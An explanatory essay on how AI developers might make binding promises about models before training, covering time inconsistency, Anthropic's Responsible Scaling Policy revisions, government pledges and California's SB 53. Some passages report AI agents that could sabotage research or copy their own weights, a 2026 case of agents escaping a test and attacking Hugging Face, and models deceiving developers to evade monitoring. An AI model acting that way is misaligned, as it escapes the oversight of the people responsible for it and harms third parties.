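# How AI Developers Could Make Binding Promises About a Model Before Training It

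## What is a commitment made before training, and what makes it credible?

A commitment made before training is a promise about an AI model that does not exist yet. The company that plans to build the model (the developer) states how it will test the model, when it will release it, and what it will or won't use it for in-house. Many large developers already publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, and much of the content of these policies concerns future models. Others may act on such promises. For example, a company may rent chips to the developer, or a regulator may let the training run go ahead, because of what the developer has promised to do months later.

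A promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the developer to keep it even though breaking it would benefit the developer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, uses a weaker definition, calling a commitment credible when other actors believe that the promisor will follow through. The stricter definition is more useful to anyone who has to rely on a promise, because people can believe an empty one.

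### From plan to release

To build a frontier model, one near the limit of what current systems can do, a developer first decides how large the training run will be, usually as a total of FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and finds the data and the money. It then needs a very large number of chips. Some developers own their data centres, and others rent from a compute provider. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data. In later phases, the developer trains it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

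Testing, or evaluation, can begin before training ends, and so can internal deployment, the use of the model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Release comes last, either through a paid service or by publishing the weights, which cannot be recalled afterward.

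| Stage | What the developer needs from others | Who could rely on a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Money, and a permit where the law demands one | Investors, regulators |
| Hiring chips | A contract for a great many chips at once | The compute provider |
| Training | Continued supply of those chips | The provider and any regulator that can still stop the run |
| Testing | An evaluator's time, if the tests are external | The evaluator, regulators |
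| Internal deployment | Little beyond chips to run the model | Staff, regulators, the public |
| Release | Customers, and chips to serve them | Customers, regulators, rival developers |

The developer most needs other people's consent in the rows near the top of the table. Once the training run is over, a provider of the chips has little left to withhold from training, and the developer can move the weights to another data centre.

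### Testing, release and use inside the company

Promises made before training differ in what they cover. A promise about evaluation covers which tests are run, who runs them, how long the testers get and what happens to the results. It is weak on its own, because a developer that promised only to test can still release the model after a bad result.

A promise about release states the conditions for letting outsiders use the model. Its main advantage is that outsiders notice a breach quickly, at least if the product carries the model's name.

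Promises about internal deployment are much harder to check, but they cover risks that the other two can miss. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 post from the evaluation group METR, points out that AI agents working inside a company could try to sabotage research or copy their own weights to outside machines, and that some of this could happen during training. Tests run just before release would be too late to prevent it. A developer could therefore fully keep a promise about release and still run the risk that worried the provider.

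Two people can interpret a promise "not to deploy" a model differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly cover internal use.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer wants to rent chips for a training run that costs $2 billion. The compute provider will not supply them without assurances, so the developer promises not to release the model or use it for internal research until an outside evaluator has tested it for 90 days and reported that it meets a stated standard. Breaking the promise would earn the developer $1.5 billion more than keeping it.

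Let V be the finished model's value to the developer if the developer keeps the promise, before subtracting the cost of the training run, and suppose V is more than $2 billion.

| When | Choice | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Refuse the promise and get no chips | 0 |
| Before training | Promise, train, and keep the promise | V − $2 billion |
| After training | Keep the promise | V − $2 billion |
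| After training | Break the promise | V − $0.5 billion |

Before training, the developer does better by promising than by refusing, and it may sincerely intend to keep its promise. After training, the $2 billion is spent whether or not it does, so only the extra $1.5 billion from breaking the promise affects its choice. The provider can foresee this, so if nothing else holds the developer to its word, a provider that cares about the tests should refuse to supply the chips. The developer then loses a run that it would gladly have carried out under the promise. The ability to bind itself is therefore worth V − $2 billion to the developer.

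Real developers do lose something when they delay. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled holding back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, with "real commercial consequences". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI companies now need to slow down. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage on Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, which calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The 90 days in the example are about twice as long and come after the run, while a finished model sits idle.

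### Why the best plan changes

Economists call this kind of reversal time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account of it, focused on governments, in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and that later choices will follow the same principle. The plan that is best when viewed from the start is often not consistent in this sense.

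In one of their examples, society would be better off with no houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their cost. A government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people who expect it to protect existing houses will build there anyway, and the government will then build the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who foresee that policy have less reason to invent.

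The mathematics for two periods is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in each period, x₁ and x₂ the decisions that other people take, and S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) a measure of how good the outcome is. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on both policies through a function X₁(π₁, π₂), and x₂ depends on x₁ as well, through X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A planner who waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given and sets

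∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A planner who can fix π₂ in advance sets

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The extra term represents how the expected later policy affects what people do earlier. In the invented example, x₁ is the provider's decision to supply chips and π₂ is the developer's conduct once the model exists. The fit is loose, because supplying chips is closer to a yes-or-no decision than to a smoothly varying quantity. After training, the provider has already decided, so the developer has no reason to give that term any weight.

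The problem arises even for Kydland and Prescott's planner, who wants what society wants. A developer has a further motive to break its promise, because it keeps the $1.5 billion while other people bear much of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that even companies that sincerely intend to put safety first may face pressure from shareholders to cut corners. It concludes that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement.

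That conclusion is a little too strong, because reputation can sometimes make a promise credible. A firm that expects many future deals may keep a promise it would rather break, in order to protect those deals. But in a review of commitment devices, *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. A developer that thinks the next model will decide the race is not patient, and outsiders cannot easily monitor its internal research.

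### Binding oneself, and giving hostages

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a way to make a promise that will hold. A bargainer can gain by giving up freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than $16,000 for the house. Going over the limit would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, and the buyer can prove this by showing the seller the bet.

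That buyer uses commitment to pressure the other side, whereas someone making a promise uses it to reassure them. Schelling observes that the legal privileges of corporations include the "right" to be sued. A company needs this right to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other party must know that it has a remedy, even though the right looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives. The developer in the example is in the same position.

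A promisor can also back a promise by handing over something valuable. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, argues that the economic equivalents of hostages support ordinary trade, and Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, models this. A supplier can make a product cheaply, at a cost of v per unit, only if it first sinks an amount k into specialised equipment. The buyer orders before it learns what the product is worth to it, and may cancel once it knows. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

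If cancelling is free, the supplier has to recover k from the orders that go through, so its break-even price p solves p = v + k/(1 − p). If the buyer instead posts a hostage worth k, which the supplier receives on cancellation, the price falls to v + k. When v is 0.2 and k is 0.1, the hostage lowers the price from about 0.36 to 0.30 and raises the chance that the buyer takes delivery from about 64% to 80%. The buyer's expected gain rises from about 0.21 to 0.22, even after counting the hostages it will sometimes lose, so it might offer one without being asked.

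A holder who would profit from keeping a hostage may contrive a breach or claim one on a technicality. Williamson remarks that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her. This works if the king only needs to prove good faith, but less well if the hostage has to compensate the captor for a loss.

The holder can also misjudge what the hostage means to the giver. *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, to guarantee an agreement. John used the respite to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and could father more. Friedman concludes that Stephen overestimated the hostage's value to the father. But Stephen also could not bring himself to carry out the threat, and a pledge does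 not deter anyone if the holder will never seize it.

### Four conditions

These texts suggest that a promise about a future model has to meet four conditions before anyone should rely on it. The promise must be specific, others must be able to see a breach, the developer must either be prevented from breaking the promise or lose more than it gains by doing so, and the developer must not be able to cancel the promise alone.

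Vague terms make a broken promise easier to excuse. Schelling warns that any loophole visible to the other side weakens a commitment, and gives an example from the Marshall Plan. In 1950 the American agency that ran it announced larger allotments for countries with sound policies and smaller ones for the rest. It had set no base figures, so nobody could tell whether it had raised or lowered an allotment, and the announcement was not believable. The invented promise has similar gaps. It leaves unclear whether "internal research use" includes letting the model fix bugs in the software that trains its successor, and whether retraining the model on day 60 restarts the 90 days. How firmly the "stated standard" binds the developer also depends on its wording.

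Schelling notes that people often have to base a bargain on something they can observe instead of the thing they care about, as when a firm pays a salesman for sales rather than effort. An early release would be obvious, but early research use might leave no trace outside the company, so that half of the promise is much weaker.

One way to make a promise credible is to make breaking it so expensive that the expected loss exceeds $1.5 billion, even after allowing for the chance that nobody notices. Another is to make breaking it impossible. One of Schelling's examples is the time lock on a bank vault, which leaves a robber with nothing to gain by threatening the manager, who cannot open the door. Schelling also describes a gentler method, dividing a large bargain into small consecutive ones so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating. That works best when the gains arrive evenly,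 but a training run yields little until the end, when the developer has something very valuable.

The last condition, that the developer cannot cancel alone, rules out any policy that its author can rewrite at will, however strict the text. It does not rule out every change, and probably shouldn't, because nobody knows before training exactly what the model will be able to do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments can backfire by blocking recourse when the stakes are high, and Kydland and Prescott, who want rules to be simple and slow to change, make an exception for emergencies. The difficulty is choosing who else must agree to a change. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A compute provider that hopes to sell the developer more chips once the model is on the market may be just as willing to release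 the developer.

### Is credibility the right question?

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, doubts that commitments are a good way to judge whether an AI company is trustworthy. AI development is complex and hard to evaluate, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a commitment is credible, and they may lack the power to extract one. Asking for commitments also gives every company an incentive to seek the benefits of promising without following through. Rosenstock suggests assessing trustworthiness more broadly, from everything a company visibly does, and favours an account of trust in which a trustworthy party is competent at the task, recognises that someone is counting on it, and treats that as a compelling reason to act accordingly.

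Rosenstock's advice only partly helps a provider about to supply the chips for a $2 billion training run. Rosenstock accepts that outsiders cannot detect intentions and recommends signals that are costly or hard to fake, which is close to requiring that a breach be costly. Past good conduct is also weaker evidence than it seems if the company has never before stood to gain $1.5 billion by behaving badly.

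The objection has more force against the "stated standard". No contract can list everything that would make a model unsafe, and a developer could tune its model to pass the evaluator's particular tests. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer that did this could keep its promise as written and still release a dangerous model. Penalties for breach would not apply, so the provider would still be relying on the developer's competence and good faith.

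## How have developers' own promises held up?

Many of the promises developers have published about future models are if-then commitments. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay training or release until those safeguards are ready. This form suits a model that doesn't exist yet because the developer can commit to a response without predicting what the model will be able to do.

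Under a voluntary framework, the developer decides whether its own model has a dangerous capability and pays for the safeguards or the delay if it does. The developer therefore loses money if it finds that its model is dangerous.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

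Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is mainly meant for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It calls for filters on the model's inputs and outputs and better protection of its weights. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. The promise was therefore vaguest about the most dangerous models, where a provider or regulator would most want precision.

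The policy has gone through nine versions, and the table shows the ones that matter most for the promise to pause.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold a model back | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards did not keep risk acceptable | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The same | If a rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
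| 3.0 (February 2026) | In certain situations that depend on what rivals do | The strongest safeguards are now only recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | In those situations; in others it "would strongly consider" a pause | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could do catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this as a firm promise to pause. But Williams and Freund point out that the policy had an escape clause in a footnote. At first, Anthropic could use the clause only if a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had a comparable model and weaker safeguards, which is fairly common in a competitive industry. Anthropic did say that if it used the clause, it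 would press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 24, 2026) dropped the language that implied a pause. In it, Anthropic listed what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low and added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One measure moved to this list was security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the weights. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

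### What the current version promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the current policy when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
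- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither promise to delay applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic justifies the new policy by the prospect of such competitors, so the promises don't cover the situation that worries it most.

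The promises that don't depend on rivals are more modest. Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It has also promised to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are "not hard commitments". It has met at least one of these goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for developing an in-house method of breaking its weapons filters that works at least as well as all the outsiders in its paid bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic reported success on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with the programme's results from April to September. This is a real result, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself.

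Outsiders can check only part of this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. It must have an outside expert review a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted important information from it, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for a review. Inside the company, at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Reports, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

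Anthropic can also change the policy by itself. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so a compute provider could get no advance notice that a promise was being weakened. If Anthropic breaks a promise, its reputation would suffer, but it owes outsiders nothing under the policy. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require published frameworks, but Anthropic meets those requirements partly through a separate document.

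### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason for dropping its promise to pause is a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. This could have misled the public about the risk. Williams and Freund refer readers to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, for a detailed defence of the change. Karnofsky accepts that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause, and says that enough regulation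 to solve the problem "isn't looking likely".

Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether the conditions that trigger its commitments had been met. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Some of the promised safeguards may also be unachievable. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

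The collective action argument is a good reason not to make an unconditional promise to pause, but a weaker reason for having let people think that one existed. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Telling people early was more honest than waiting for a crisis. It was also easier for Anthropic, because nobody can point to a model it released in breach of the pause.

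### Can a promise bind if its author can rewrite it?

Some people lost trust in Anthropic over the change. They complained that the company had made its promise look more binding than it was, according to Williams and Freund, who agree that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. More generally, if a company can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it becomes burdensome, the promise doesn't commit the company to anything, because it holds only when the company would have done the same thing anyway.

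The policy's changelog gives this argument some support. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, rather than from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. Anthropic may well be right about that, but it lowered the standard just as it had to meet it, and a provider that had relied on the earlier text would have had no say.

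Still, the promises have had some effect. Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with ASL-3, and it did put the standard into effect. A promise can influence what a company builds in the years before it becomes hard to keep. Some revisions also made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. So a policy that its author can rewrite seems to help a company do what it already mostly wants to do, but it gives others much less protection once the company wants something else.

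Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They see three things Anthropic could have done: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's own staff can use. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They suggest some promises that Anthropic could easily still have made, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

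This verdict is about whether Anthropic behaved sensibly. A compute provider could agree with all of it and still be unable to rely on the policy. When a developer admits that its promise is weak, the provider mainly learns that it should look for assurance elsewhere.

### A threshold declared in advance

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which is one of the conditions in both of its remaining promises to delay. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automation. If progress is normally a ninefold gain per year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain per year.

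Anthropic rewrote this threshold in version 3.0 and revised it in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The 3.4 revision clarified that AI merely offsetting a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic then wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On November 9, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day it filed a further amendment saying that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that the report and this amendment can both be true, because the report concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction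 of the company's research.

The episode fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, since the company made a declaration early once doing so no longer threatened to bring a pause. But this is weak evidence, because a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose such things. A declaration also has fewer consequences now. It makes the Roadmap's goals apply, but it leads to a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors also holds. With its American rivals so close, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

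### Pledges made to governments

In 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary pledges to the Biden administration on safety, security and trust. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presents the pledges as a step towards an executive order and legislation.

The Trump administration obtained a new set of promises on September 29, 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal safety controls, teams to monitor them, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest compute providers, did not sign. The accord is legally voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "morally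 binding" for it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms partly as "police yourselves". Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open.

The accord at first had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee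 meet to review compliance.

Because the pledge sets dates, anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has named an auditor. But Stan notes that the pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. None of the dated steps requires a company to wait for an audit before training or releasing a model, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor had not examined.

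Developers continue to make promises of this general kind. On December 4, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development, after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles III.

### A delay already under way

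On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the stated purpose is to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

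Amodei announced two further restraints. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports this pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. This promise comes closest to the internal research clause in the invented example, but that clause required both a 90-day wait and a good report from an outside evaluator.

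| Pledge | Who can check it | Who can cancel it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment | The public can see whether a company names an auditor; only insiders and the auditor can see much more | Each company, for itself | No legal penalty; possibly the administration's goodwill |
| Delay of pretraining | Staff, and perhaps whoever supplies the chips | Anthropic | Reputation |
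| Pause on general release | Anyone who notices a new model on sale | Anthropic | Reputation |
| 14-day wait | Staff, and outside evaluators if they have enough access | Anthropic | Reputation, if anyone finds out |

Faisal (2026) confirms in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing a Joint Commitment deadline carries no penalty. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. They could make the 14-day wait easier to check if they can see which models the researchers are using and can speak publicly about what they find. Even they might struggle with borderline cases, since a model that improves a company's safety tests may also be improving its next product.

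A completed delay is a different kind of evidence from a promise to delay, which is easy to make, because the company has already given up the time and cannot get it back. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work, which is also hard to fake. This makes it more believable that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety.

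It is less clear how much a provider can infer from the delay about a finished model. Anthropic chose the delay's length and purpose itself, and it acted before the training run, when it had no new model to sell. The delay was also still under way in early December, so Anthropic had yet to fulfill part of its promise.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on the world will be small. Its *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough, and estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. But a provider that wants to know whether Anthropic keeps its word should look at what the company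 gave up by waiting, not at how much the wait slowed the field. By that measure, the 14-day wait could become useful evidence, because Anthropic will have to observe it again with every new frontier model. Each time, though, it will show only that the company can resist using a better research tool for two weeks.

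## Can law or corporate structure hold a developer to its promise?

A developer that drops a voluntary pledge risks little beyond its reputation. Law can add other consequences. A statute can require a developer to follow its own published policy, and a contract can give somebody the right to sue. A company's founding documents can also let people who would not profit from breaking the promise decide whether to keep it.

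### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law counts the computing power a developer intends to use as well as what it has already used, so it applies before the model exists.

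A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures its weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer decides nearly everything else. For example, it can commit to 90 days of outside testing or to no fixed period, but if it writes 90 days into its framework, it breaks the law by allowing less.

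The law also sets a timetable for disclosure:

- By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
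- It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification.

A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban does little about time inconsistency, because a promise the developer sincerely meant before training was not a lie. Only the duty to comply with the framework covers a later change of mind, and the developer can rewrite the framework.

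Nobody else has to agree to the change, and the law requires no advance notice. On a plain reading, the developer could finish training, cut the 90-day wait to ten days, release the model on day 11 and publish its reasons two weeks later. Anthropic's own rule on publishing changes is slightly stricter than the law.

A developer that breaks its framework without changing it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Let B be the gain from breaking the promise, F the penalty per violation, n the number of violations and q the chance that the attorney general sues and wins. The penalty deters a developer that cares only about money if

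q · n · F > B.

If B is $1.5 billion and F is $1 million, the penalties would exceed the gain only if there were more than 1,500 violations, even if the state were certain to win. The statute has no rule for counting violations. If a court treated each of the 90 missing days as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $90 million, or 6% of the gain.

### The first year of enforcement

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to do this checking, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the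 attorney general's suspicions.

The statute's text mostly supports the objection. It does not require audits, and the developer writes the summaries that the state receives. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how the law works. This may be the most important choice for a relying party, since a vague framework is easy to comply with.

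Whistleblowers could help with the part of the hypothetical promise that is hardest to check. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Such an employee who saw researchers using the model on day 30 could therefore report it, if the framework clearly prohibited that use.

Unclear wording has already caused one dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models that posed a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained its reading in the safety report released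 with the model, so anyone relying on the promise would have learned of that reading only once the model was on sale.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The reason may be how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

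California instead turned to older laws. On November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). According to the state, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI answered that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified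 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

If the state wins, a developer's public assurances will have had legal consequences without any special AI statute. Each defendant faces a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, so a single defendant would have to commit 600,000 violations to owe $1.5 billion. But the state has also asked the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In the invented example, such an order could take away the whole gain from breaking the promise, if the state could show which profits came from the breach.

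State enforcement would probably come too late to protect the tests themselves. Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and filed suit about four months after the attack. That is fast for a case of this size, but a 90-day testing period would already have ended. A provider also can't make an attorney general act. SB 53 gives it no right to sue on its own behalf, so if the state declines to bring a case, there is no penalty.

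### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

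New York will have one advantage over California, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office might be able to require clearer frameworks before a dispute arises. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

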